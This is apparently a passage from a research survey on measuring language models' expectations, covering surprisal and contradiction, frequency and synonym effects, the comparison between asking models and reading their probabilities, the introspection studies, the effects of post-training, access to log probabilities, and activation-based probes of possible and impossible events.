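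If the critical word has several tokens, *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses only the first token's surprisal. This is simpler than adding up the surprisals of all the tokens, but it ignores the rest of the word. Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) describe a problem with adding them up in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*. In many models, a token marks where a word begins but not where it ends, so the probability of "John" includes the probability of "Johnson". Their correction accounts for how likely a new word is to start after "John". In one example, the corrected surprisal is 15.4 for "mat" and 13.8 for "matron". If "matron" starts with the token "mat", addition could not give "matron" the lower surprisal, because further tokens can only add surprisal.

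Some testers add up the surprisals of all the words in a sentence. If two sentences differ in only one word, the surprisals before that word cancel out when the tester subtracts one total from the other.

### Surprisal and contradiction

Shi and colleagues tested whether surprisal rises when one sentence contradicts another. They put pairs of sentences into the frame "Since ..., therefore ..." and averaged the surprisals of the content words in the second sentence. They tested four open-weight models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on pairs from three sources. They drew 1,000 pairs, half of them contradictions, from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people have labelled. The 120 bAbI pairs describe where people are, such as "Mary is in the kitchen" and "Mary is in the bedroom". The Wikidata pairs state simple facts, such as the capital of Malta.

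The table gives the results as AUC, the chance that a random contradictory pair scores higher than a random pair without a contradiction. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect result is 1.

| Sentence pairs | AUC from surprisal | AUC from sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.67–0.70 | 0.48 |
| bAbI | 0.56–0.87 | 0.53 |
| Wikidata | 0.98–1.00 | 0.49–0.53 |

Surprisal therefore carries information about contradiction that sentence length does not explain, but the link is modest on ordinary sentences. In an SNLI sample with the natural mix of labels, where 31 percent of pairs were contradictions, a surprisal threshold was right about 71 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for always answering "no contradiction". The Wikidata results are nearly perfect partly because the models had already learned the facts. One model could separate the true capitals from the false ones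 quite well without seeing the first sentence.

Adding a false statement before a prompt shows how much surprisal depends on context. After "The capital of Malta is" alone, "Valletta" had a surprisal of 0.16 and "Brasília" 18.1. When the researchers added a sentence before the prompt saying that the capital was Brasília, the surprisal of "Valletta" rose to 2.5. In the frame "Since the capital of Malta is Brasília, therefore the capital of Malta is", it rose to 12.8. These increases came from the model predicting how a text with a false premise would continue, not from a change in its belief about Malta.

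The method failed on some simple contradictions. After "John is in the bedroom. John is in the", Llama gave "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal, although it identified the contradiction when the researchers asked about it. "Kitchen" also had the third-lowest surprisal after a sentence saying that John was not in the kitchen. Shi and colleagues suggest that models assign lower surprisal to words that are common in their training data or that have just appeared in the text.

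### Frequency, length and synonyms

Common words have lower surprisal than rare ones in most contexts. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) compares "He went to the store" with "Cordelia went to the store". Both are grammatical, but a well-trained model should assign the first a higher probability, because few texts are about anyone called Cordelia.

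Longer text tends to have higher total surprisal because the total is summed over tokens. Testers often divide by the number of tokens, but this can overcorrect, since the end of a long word is usually easy to predict from its beginning. Suppose a rare name has two tokens with surprisals of 12 bits and 0 bits, and an alternative word has one token with a surprisal of 8 bits. The name has the higher total (12 against 8) but the lower average (6 against 8).

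Synonyms complicate surprisal tests because a model divides its probability among all the ways of expressing an idea. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option listed is "whirlpool bath", but a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option. Similarly, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

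*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition cannot change the model's choice if all unlisted answers together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the only two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the unlisted answers share the remaining 0.2. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the weaker option, its total would be 0.4, which is still less than 0.6.

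### Subtracting a neutral context

The usual correction is to measure the same word in a neutral context and subtract:

C = S(word in context) − S(word in neutral context)

A negative C means that the context made the word more likely, and the option with the lowest C wins. For the bath question, Holtzman and colleagues used "? the answer is:" as the neutral context. They keep this short cue because probabilities with no context at all varied wildly. The numbers below are illustrative:

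| Option | In context | In neutral context | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 12 bits | 20 bits | −8 bits |
| Cup | 10 bits | 11 bits | −1 bit |

"Cup" has the lower plain surprisal (10 bits, against 12 for "whirlpool bath"), so it ranks first. After the correction, "whirlpool bath" ranks well ahead, because the question made it 256 times as likely (2⁸) and "cup" only twice as likely.

Subtracting one surprisal from the other removes whatever adds the same amount to both, such as a word's general rarity and, roughly, its length. The effect of competing synonyms can cancel too. If people who mean a bath write "whirlpool bath" one time in a hundred in either context, that choice of words adds 6.6 bits to both surprisals. But if the question makes "bathtub" an especially natural choice, some of the synonyms' effect remains in the difference.

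With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33 to 58 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and from 61 to 67 percent on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question. But it lowered accuracy from 74 to 63 percent on ARC-Easy, another set of science questions. One possible reason is that an answer may be likely in general because it is usually right, and the correction removes that advantage.

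A tester who keeps the critical word and changes the context, as Lee and colleagues did, doesn't need the correction. The neutral surprisal would be the same for both sentences, so it would cancel out of the difference.

### Ratings as a way around wording

Katz reduces the competition between wordings by having the model end a text with a number. The text describes a scale, such as 1 (no causal content) to 5 (very strong causal content), then gives a statement and ends with "Rating:". The tester looks up the surprisal of each number. These values form an ordinal surprisal curve, and the number with the lowest surprisal is the model's rating.

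The curve also shows how sure the model is. The tester rescales the probabilities of the five numbers so that they add up to 1, then calculates their entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 bits if one number has all the probability and 2.3 bits if all five are equally likely. A written answer of "4" would not show this difference.

Katz tried the method on four Qwen2.5 models. On a scale from 1 to 9, the two models with 14 billion parameters gave a garden bug a high ecological rating and a software bug a high technological one. Over 90 items, their ratings differed from Katz's own by about 1.4 points, while the 3-billion-parameter model's differed by almost 3. In a simpler version with two options, the models judged whether 100 statements were causal. The best averaged 77 percent and the smallest 53 percent, compared with the 63 percent that always answering "not causal" would have scored.

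This method brings back some of the task demands that direct measurement is meant to avoid, because the model has to understand the scale. A low score may mean only that the model didn't understand it.

### Related words and impossible events

The neutral-context correction does not remove the effect of relatedness. A word that suits the topic becomes more likely in context even if it makes no sense in the sentence. In earlier work, models were tested on a story about waiting in a long line at an art museum, with "line" as the correct final word. They gave "painting" a higher probability than "toothbrush" in that position, although both are absurd. *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models* (2022) tested words that were related or unrelated to the most expected word, and relatedness affected surprisal in every model.

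*When Context Misleads* reports a similar effect with the word "again". What someone does "again" should depend on what that person did before. Surprisal was lowest when both the relevant earlier event and a distractor matched the critical word, and highest when neither did. The distractor affected surprisal, though it should not have.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models give a possible sentence a higher probability than an impossible one that ends in a more related word. For example, "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" is unlikely but possible, while the same sentence ending in "brake" is impossible, though "brake" is related to "car". The study tested 35 base models on 154 pairs in English, and a subset of them on 57 pairs in Mandarin. In this comparison, the hardest in the study, every model favored the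 possible sentence no more often than chance. The models did much better when the impossible sentence ended in an unrelated word such as "stamp".

Larger models were no better. In the Pythia family, accuracy on the hardest comparison never rose above chance during training, and in the larger models it seemed to get worse. In a joint analysis, the evidence for an effect of word frequency was even stronger than the evidence for an effect of relatedness or of how typical the event was.

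The neutral-context correction would adjust for word frequency, but the wrong answer could still come out as less surprising. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that "explorer" has a surprisal of 15 bits in both contexts, while "brake" has 16 bits in the neutral context and 13 after the words about the car. The corrected score is 0 bits for "explorer" and −3 bits for "brake", so "brake" is still the less surprising word.

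The result shows that a tester cannot assume the less surprising sentence is the one the model treats as possible. But it would be too strong to conclude that these models cannot tell possible events from impossible ones. All the impossible sentences were of one kind, in which a lifeless thing does something only a person or animal could do. A model that predicts text should also give words about cars a high probability in a sentence about a car.

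### Impossible and inconceivable

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) got a more favourable result with even stranger events in *Shades of Zero*. They wrote 70 beginnings with several endings each. For example, chilling a drink using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, using fire is impossible, and using "yesterday" is inconceivable, because it makes no sense in any imaginable world. A fifth ending, "onto", was ungrammatical.

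In all five neural language models, average surprisal rose in that order. The researchers averaged over tokens to allow for length and adjusted for how often each ending occurs in a large body of text. The inconceivable endings were more common than the others, which should have lowered their surprisal. A simpler model based on counts of word sequences reliably distinguished only the ungrammatical endings, so the neural models had learned more than how often phrases occur.

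The two studies are compatible. *Shades of Zero* did not adjust for relatedness, and a freezer has more to do with baking a cake than a sigh does. Some of the difference between impossible and inconceivable endings may therefore come from relatedness. Researchers could test this by writing inconceivable endings that are related to the topic and impossible ones that aren't, as Michaelov and colleagues did for possible and impossible events.

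Human participants could usually sort the impossible events from the inconceivable ones. But when they rated how likely the events were on a scale from 0 to 100, the averages were 5.0 for impossible events and 4.2 for inconceivable ones, which was not a significant difference. A gap in surprisal between two such sentences may therefore reflect how strange the wording is rather than a difference in the probability the model assigns to the events themselves.

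### The dispute over possible language

Linguists have a similar argument about grammar. They call a sentence possible if it follows the rules of a language, even if its meaning is absurd. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) argue that surprisal cannot identify ungrammatical sentences, because other kinds of oddness raise it just as much.

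They started with 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the endings. "Cold beer" is fine but less frequent, "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is odd and "cold laptops" is absurd. They reasoned that if surprisal tracked grammar, "water cold" should raise it most. In all eight models, the absurd endings raised surprisal more than the ungrammatical ones did. The odd endings also raised it more than the ungrammatical ones in one model, but the two did not differ significantly in the other seven.

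Hu and colleagues, in their paper on grammaticality, had answered an earlier form of this argument. Leivada and two colleagues had written that if probability revealed grammaticality, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. The reply is that a sentence's probability depends on both its message and its grammar. In a simplified version of their model:

Surprisal of a grammatical sentence ≈ M

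Surprisal of the same message with an error ≈ M + E

Here M is the surprisal of the message and E is the surprisal the error adds. Subtracting the surprisal of the grammatical sentence in a matched pair from that of the ungrammatical one leaves E, so matched pairs can be used to test what a model has learned about grammar. A single surprisal threshold can't separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones because M varies so much between sentences. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons emerging.

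Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. On standard English pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80 percent of the time. When the researchers pooled the sentences and ignored the pairs, the AUC for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by probability was no higher than 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency.

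This account also explains the result for "cold laptops". The sentence is grammatical, but its message is extremely improbable, so M is large. The comparison with "water cold" is also uneven, because "water cold" keeps two words that suit the context, while "cold laptops" introduces a word that does not.

In a revised version of their paper, Leivada and colleagues object that matched pairs seem to reveal grammar only because researchers build them with grammatical errors and nothing else wrong. That is true, but any controlled experiment works this way. The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. A well-matched pair can show that a model is sensitive to a particular kind of violation, although surprisal alone cannot show which kind a sentence contains.

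### Unpredictable but expected

Some contexts lead people to expect something unusual without telling them what. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, used texts in which Mary is either a surprising or a boring person and digs a hole with either a fork or a shovel. In earlier experiments, people tended to read about the fork faster and the shovel more slowly when Mary was surprising. By the end of the sentence, they even tended to read the fork version faster than the shovel version.

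Liu and colleagues looked for these effects in the surprisal of nine language models. Calling Mary surprising lowered the surprisal of "fork" and raised that of "shovel" in all nine, but "shovel" always remained more likely. The same happened when Mary described a dream instead of something she had done. Subtler cues, such as the sentence structure "What she was digging the hole with was", had inconsistent effects.

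"Fork" never becomes more probable than "shovel" because someone who behaves surprisingly might dig with a fork, a hat or a dinner plate, and the model divides its probability among all of them. Synonyms split probability in the same way, but here the competing words name different things. A word can therefore have high surprisal even when it is the kind of word the context calls for.

The researchers also asked reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to rate how expected each word was. These ratings did favour the fork in every kind of context except text-message conversations. Liu and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to such cues comes from reasoning after the fact, not from the models' next-word predictions.

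However, the rating score was the change from a version of the text without the cue, whereas the surprisal test measured only whether "fork" was more likely than "shovel". If the surprisals are similarly corrected by subtracting those from the version with the boring Mary, the result favors "fork" in all nine models, because its surprisal fell while that of "shovel" rose. Some of the apparent advantage of asking may therefore come from this difference in scoring.

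## Asking a model against measuring it

A fairer comparison between asking and measuring gives one model the same items in both forms and scores the two in the same way.

### One item in two forms

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested models on sentence pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". To measure plausibility directly, they added up the log probabilities of the words in each sentence, and a model passed if the more plausible sentence had the higher total. To get a prompted answer, they numbered the sentences, asked "Which sentence is more plausible?" and told the model to respond with 1 or 2. They then compared the probabilities of the labels "1" and "2" rather than those of the sentences themselves.

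The researchers tested three models with 7 billion parameters, before and after post-training. These are some of the results for Mistral on pairs in which two people swap roles:

| Method | Base | Post-trained | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probabilities | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Choice between the two sentences | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Rating of each sentence from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| Yes or no for each sentence | 14% | 46% | 25% |

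After post-training, the choice question worked better than the probabilities, but the other questions did not. The other two models, Falcon and MPT, scored at chance on every question, although they gave the right sentence the higher probability in 71 to 79 percent of these pairs. Someone who only asked Falcon questions would have wrongly concluded that it had learned nothing about who tutors whom.

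### How far answers and probabilities agree

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already made this comparison across four tasks. They used three Flan-T5 models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generations.

| Task | Example | Question to the model |
|---|---|---|
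| Predict a word | "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | What comes next? |
| Compare two words | "The archer released the" arrow or interview | Which is more likely? |
| Judge one sentence | "Every child have studied" | Is this good English? |
| Compare two sentences | The same sentence with "has" and with "have" | Which is better English? |

Each question came in three forms. The simplest usually put the text right before the answer. Another gave an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant", and the most complex put the text further from the answer.

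The first task is the clearest test, because the question asks for what the model already computes. A model that handled it perfectly would give "wings" the same probability with or without the question. The models did not, and direct measurement nearly always gave better results. The two methods also tended to agree less as the task became less like word prediction and as the question became less direct. Models did better at comparing two sentences than at judging one alone.

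One exception was a small trial with Mandarin sentence pairs, in which GPT-3.5 got about 80 percent right when asked and 60 percent when measured directly. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may do badly on a Chinese sentence with nothing before it, and that the Chinese wording of the question helped. If so, putting neutral Chinese text before each sentence might have raised the directly measured score too.

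Hu and Levy compare the gap to linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker manages to do on a given occasion). On this view, a model's probabilities are closer to its competence, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. They do not reject questions altogether. Some questions would be hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less grammatical.

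Results from larger models have since weakened the case against asking. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open-weight models on grammar. Those with at least 70 billion parameters did better when asked than when measured, while the smaller ones did better when measured.

Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that asking worked better than measuring directly, even in models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The paper tested whether models infer from "The movie is good" that the movie is not excellent. However, the direct measurement compared "The movie is not excellent" with "The movie is excellent", and the extra word "not" adds surprisal to the sentence that should have less. The right answer is also option 1 in all of Cho's examples of the two-option questions, so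 a habit of answering "1" could explain some of the nearly perfect scores.

### Do the answers report the model's own probabilities?

A model can answer a grammar question correctly without reporting anything about itself, because it may have learned the rule from textbooks. Song and colleagues studied whether a model introspects, by which they mean that its answers draw on information about its own probabilities that no other model has.

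For each pair of sentences they calculated two preferences:

D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

M = log P("1") − log P("2")

The researchers measured D directly and calculated M from the model's answer to a question about the pair, averaged over both orders of the sentences. They then correlated one model's M with its own D and with every other model's D.

A model's answers can correlate more strongly with its own D than with another model's even if the model doesn't introspect. Llama's answers might predict Llama's probabilities better than they predict Qwen's simply because Llama learned to produce both from the same text. The test therefore needs a second model that is nearly identical to the first. The OLMo 2 family includes such models, which differ only in their random seed. If one of them introspects, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict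 those of an OLMo model that differs only in seed.

The study used 1,048 grammar pairs and concentrated on the 294 on which the models differed. It also used 4,000 items in which the model chose between two final words for a text. Half of the texts were ordinary sentences from Wikipedia and the news, and half were nonsense or random words. On ordinary sentences, a model's answers and probabilities can match just because both are correct. The meaningless texts have no right answer, so this can't explain a match on them.

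For the OLMo models, the published regressions imply these average correlations:

| Items | With the model's own probabilities | With other OLMo models' probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar pairs that divided the models | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| Wikipedia | 0.361 | 0.354 |
| News | 0.398 | 0.395 |
| Nonsense | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| Random words | 0.188 | 0.180 |

None of the differences is significant. Across all 21 models, a model's answers generally predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but had no extra advantage in predicting its own.

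Even within one model, the methods agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. For example, if each method were right on 90 pairs out of 100, they would agree on 82 by chance, and on 86 or 87 with a kappa of 0.25. Only about three of each method's 10 errors would be on the same pairs.

A model's answers are usually correct and predict its probabilities to some extent, but they predict them no better than they predict those of closely related models. Asking a model is therefore a poor way to find out whether training has given it an expectation that similar models lack. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result for behaviour such as sycophancy. The average behaviour of other models predicted what a model would do with a mean score of 0.53, while the model's own report scored 0.04, which is almost no relationship.

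### How much the null result supports

Song and colleagues found no evidence of introspection, which is weaker than finding evidence that there is none. Pasternak stresses that their conclusion rests on null results. The OLMo correlations partly address this objection, because the estimated advantages are tiny as well as uncertain. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger closed models might give a different result. The OLMo models in the study had only 7 or 13 billion parameters and were all base models, which are not trained to answer questions. The study had no twins for the largest models, so its most careful comparison leaves out the models most likely to introspect.

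Other experiments have given positive results. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one by Binder and colleagues, in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues reply that the two models were not matched for similarity, and that the first model's training may have created the ability. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models could sometimes detect that researchers had altered their activations, and the most capable models tested did best.

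In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that this shows introspection. They gave four open-weight models a third kind of trial, in which only the text of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. In these trials too, the models often reported that their activations had been altered, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual, whatever its source. Singh and colleagues could not run this control on the original Claude models.

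They also re-examined a test in which a model had to predict whether a fact it had learned or a text contradicting it would influence it more. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters sorted 46 percent of cases correctly into three groups. A simple classifier got 50 percent right using only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", so a model could reach that accuracy without examining its own beliefs.

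### Two methods, perhaps two kinds of knowledge

Pasternak's October 2026 study of emphasis offers a different reason why answers and probabilities disagree. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the natural reply is "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" rather than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and tested 17 post-trained models with up to 35 billion parameters.

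All 17 models did better than chance when their surprise was measured, and the small ones did worse when asked instead. But the three best results in the study came from asking models to choose between the two sentences. The largest Gemma 4 model reached 95 percent with one wording and 92 percent with another, and a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters reached 91 percent. Asking for a yes or no about one sentence at a time worked much worse.

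Pasternak suggests that unusual typography distorts the probabilities. If so, even stranger typography should distort them more, so in a second experiment he marked the stressed word with random strings of symbols. Accuracy generally fell, but it fell more for probabilities than for the choice question. Each model was tested with two wordings of the choice question, giving 34 comparisons with the probabilities. The choice question was significantly better in 5 of them with normal emphasis and in 12 with random symbols.

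Pasternak proposes that asking a model and measuring its probabilities may draw on different knowledge, because a model must both interpret text and continue it, loosely like comprehension and production in people. On this view, the answers are as good a guide to the model as the probabilities, even if they involve no introspection. A model's answer about what it believes could then differ from what its surprisal suggests without either being wrong.

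The results with random symbols support his explanation of the accuracy gap better than the idea that the model has two kinds of knowledge. A model might use the same knowledge in both tests, with the odd symbols only adding noise to the probabilities. This could be tested by first showing the model several sentences with the same symbols, so that they were no longer unexpected. If the probabilities were then as accurate as the answers to the choice question, style alone would explain the gap.

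### What post-training does to probabilities

Post-training helps models answer questions, but it also changes the probabilities that direct measurement relies on. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares how 15 base models and their post-trained versions pick a number from a range of 30. Every post-trained version spread its probability less evenly than its base model. One small Gemma 3 model had no preference for 17 before post-training and gave it a probability of 0.9996 afterwards.

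Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, traced this through the stages of training. They told models to choose among options with given probabilities and measured the distance between the actual choices and the target, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the largest possible distance. For OLMo 2, the distance was 0.24 for the base model and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three stages of post-training. Extra training of another model on code and other ordinary text did not increase the distance.

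A surprise test can mislead when a model's outputs don't match the probabilities it states. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flip a fair coin, it said heads 85 percent of the time. That corresponds to a surprisal of 0.2 bits for heads and 2.7 bits for tails, while a fair coin would give 1 bit for each. A tester might conclude that the model expects heads, yet GPT-4o could describe the right probabilities almost perfectly when asked for them.

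This is hardly impressive for the coin, since the instructions already gave the answer. A test on 100 opinion survey questions is more convincing. GPT-4o's distance from the real results was 0.22 when it described how the public would answer and 0.46 when it answered as 100 separate people.

Matched pairs are partly protected from this. Suppose post-training squared every probability and rescaled them to add up to 1. Odds of 4 to 1 would become 16 to 1, and the difference in surprisal would double from 2 bits to 4, but the same option would still be more probable. This may be why post-training made little difference to accuracy on the other two sets of sentences that Kauf and colleagues used. Comparing the size of surprise scores between a base model and its post-trained version is less reliable.

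Post-training can change a model's preferences as well as sharpen them. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, one base model's most likely number was 17, but its post-trained version gave 15 a probability of 0.993. Mistral's drop from 82 to 73 percent on the role-swapping pairs also means that some preferences reversed.

The effect also depends on the kind of post-training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines two versions of a Qwen2.5 model trained by reinforcement learning to solve reasoning problems. In the models' own solutions to math problems, next-word probabilities had barely changed at more than 83 percent of positions in one version and 98 percent in the other.

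What a model writes may be becoming more useful relative to the probabilities of its answer words. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) had GPT models judge summaries. On subjective questions, scores based on the probabilities of the possible ratings held up better with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while the confidence the models stated in words held up better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But Hsiao's full prompt for stated confidence also warned the models against overconfidence and had them argue both sides first, which the probability method did not. Both methods also begin with a question, so the study compares ways of reading an answer and doesn't test whether to ask for one.

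### Who can see the probabilities

Direct measurement is possible only if the tester can get the probabilities, and many companies do not provide them. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed the option to look up arbitrary words in one GPT-3.5 model two days before a conference accepted their paper. Hsiao lists what later models offer through their developers' interfaces:

| Model | Released | Probabilities available |
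|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 2024–2025 | 20 most likely tokens |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | December 2025, March 2026 | 5 most likely tokens, in some configurations |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 20 most likely tokens |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | November 2025, February 2026 | None |
| All Claude models | – | None |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can read its probabilities, but companies that host these models may not pass the probabilities on. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked OpenRouter, a service that gives access to more than 500 models from many providers, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Only 23 percent of the connections they could reach returned any probabilities. The probabilities also varied slightly between identical requests, so detecting a small difference in surprisal may take repeated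 measurements.

A list of the five most likely tokens is poorly suited to a surprise test because a surprising word is unlikely to be on it. If the fifth token has a probability of 0.01, the tester learns only that any missing token has a surprisal of at least 6.6 bits. If both words in a matched pair are missing, the tester can't compare them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports that some interfaces give probabilities for text the model writes but not for text the researcher supplies, such as the last sentence of a story. So the study instead asked GPT-4o a yes-or-no question and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which brings back the task demands of a question.

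Katz mentions repeated sampling as another substitute. The tester has the model continue the text many times and counts how often each word appears. This works for likely words, but surprising ones require many more samples. A word with a probability of 0.001 has about a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples.

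## Reading expectations from activations

Surprisal and prompted answers both come from a model's output probabilities, so they show only the information that reaches the output. A model may compute something in its middle layers that barely affects which word it predicts next. Researchers look for such information by reading the activations directly.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether various conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered yes all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions did not follow. Yet the margin by which its probabilities favored "yes" over "no" was larger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.89). A probe trained on activations from the middle of the network reached an AUC of 0.96.

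When a model can only answer yes or no, its answer depends entirely on the margin between the two, which depends entirely on the last layer's activations. Each step can lose information about the conclusion but cannot add any. The same is true of the step from text to activations, and the text already determines whether the conclusion follows. A probe's success is therefore interesting only because the probe is too simple to work out the logic alone, so the model must have done much of the reasoning.

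### Averaging sentences into a direction

The simplest kind of probe is a difference-of-means direction. The tester runs a model on pairs of sentences from two classes, such as probable and impossible events, and records the activations at the same point in each. The direction is the average difference within the pairs:

d = average of (a₁ − a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations for the two sentences in a pair. Real models have hundreds or thousands of activations at each point in each layer, but two are enough for an illustration:

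| Sentence | Activations |
|---|---|
| Someone chilled a drink using ice | (4, 3) |
| Someone chilled a drink using fire | (1, 1) |
| Someone built a bridge out of steel | (5, 1) |
| Someone built a bridge out of soup | (2, 3) |

The differences are (3, 2) for the drinks and (3, −2) for the bridges, so the average is (3, 0). The differences in the second activation cancel out because they are equal and opposite, while the first activation is higher for the probable event in both pairs.

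The tester then projects each new sentence onto the direction by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in d and adding the results. If "Someone cleaned a car" has activations (3, 2) and "Someone cleaned a cloud" has (1, 4), the projections are 9 and 3. The car sentence has the higher value, so the projections correctly rank it as more probable.

Averaging removes the quirks of single pairs, but it keeps every consistent difference between the two classes, including ones the tester did not mean to measure. If the impossible sentences all contained rarer words, the direction would partly measure word rarity.

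### Probable, impossible and inconceivable events

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this recipe to the sentences from Hu and colleagues' *Shades of Zero*, which describe probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. They calculated a direction for each pair of categories from the activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. To choose a layer, they repeatedly calculated the direction from four fifths of the sentences and tested it on the rest.

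They then tried the directions on three other sets of sentences. One included biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings, whereas the impossible events in *Shades of Zero* break the laws of physics. Another contained sensible sentences with their words reordered, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". The third contained pairs in which the nonsensical sentence had the word more related to its context. For example, scientific research funded by a traveler is unlikely but possible, while research funded by a microscope makes no sense.

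In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probabilities on every pair of categories in the new sentences, sometimes by a wide margin. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) puts the directions' accuracy at roughly 85 percent even for similar categories, such as improbable and impossible events. The directions also worked for pairs like the traveler and the microscope, where Michaelov and colleagues found that sentence probabilities are misleading. Results were mixed in smaller models, where sentence probabilities were better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones.

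These models therefore seem to encode more about what is possible than their word predictions show, though correcting the sentence probabilities for word frequency might narrow the gap.

The distinctions appeared in a consistent order as models got larger, as training went on, and from earlier to later layers. Models first distinguished inconceivable events from the others, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible, a distinction young children also find difficult.

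### Where people disagree

People do not always agree on what is possible, so Lepori and colleagues tested whether the directions could predict how opinions divide. They projected each sentence onto three directions: probable against improbable, improbable against impossible, and impossible against inconceivable. From these three numbers, a simple statistical model predicted the share of people who would choose each category, after fitting to all the other sentences. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

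| Someone is about to... | Predicted "possible", from directions | Predicted "possible", from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

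The researchers picked these examples, but the directions also predicted all three sets of human judgments better overall than sentence probability did. The directions had an advantage because they supply three numbers and sentence probability supplies one. However, three random directions predicted the judgments less well, so the extra numbers cannot fully explain the result.

The researchers also compared the projections with people's ratings of the sentences. The probable–improbable direction correlated strongly with how likely people thought an event was, and much less with the other ratings. The improbable–impossible direction correlated with several ratings, including how likely the event was, how easy the sentence was to picture, whether it made sense and how grammatical it was, so it is hard to tell what that direction measures. The impossible–inconceivable direction correlated mainly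 with how easy a sentence was to picture and how much it brought physical objects and places to mind.

Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may use imagination to tell the impossible from the inconceivable, but the correlation may have a simpler explanation. The inconceivable sentences in *Shades of Zero* put an abstract noun where a concrete one belongs, as in baking a cake inside a sigh. A direction made from them could just measure how concrete the words are, and concrete things are easier to picture. None of the three new test sets contained both impossible and inconceivable events, so they could not rule this explanation out.

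### Hidden factual knowledge

A model might also encode facts that it fails to state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that allows a comparison between the two. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers and form every possible pair of one with the other. Knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

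K = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs

Knowledge is external (expressed by the model) if it is measured with a score that uses only output probabilities, and internal if the score can use activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score orders more pairs correctly than the best external score.

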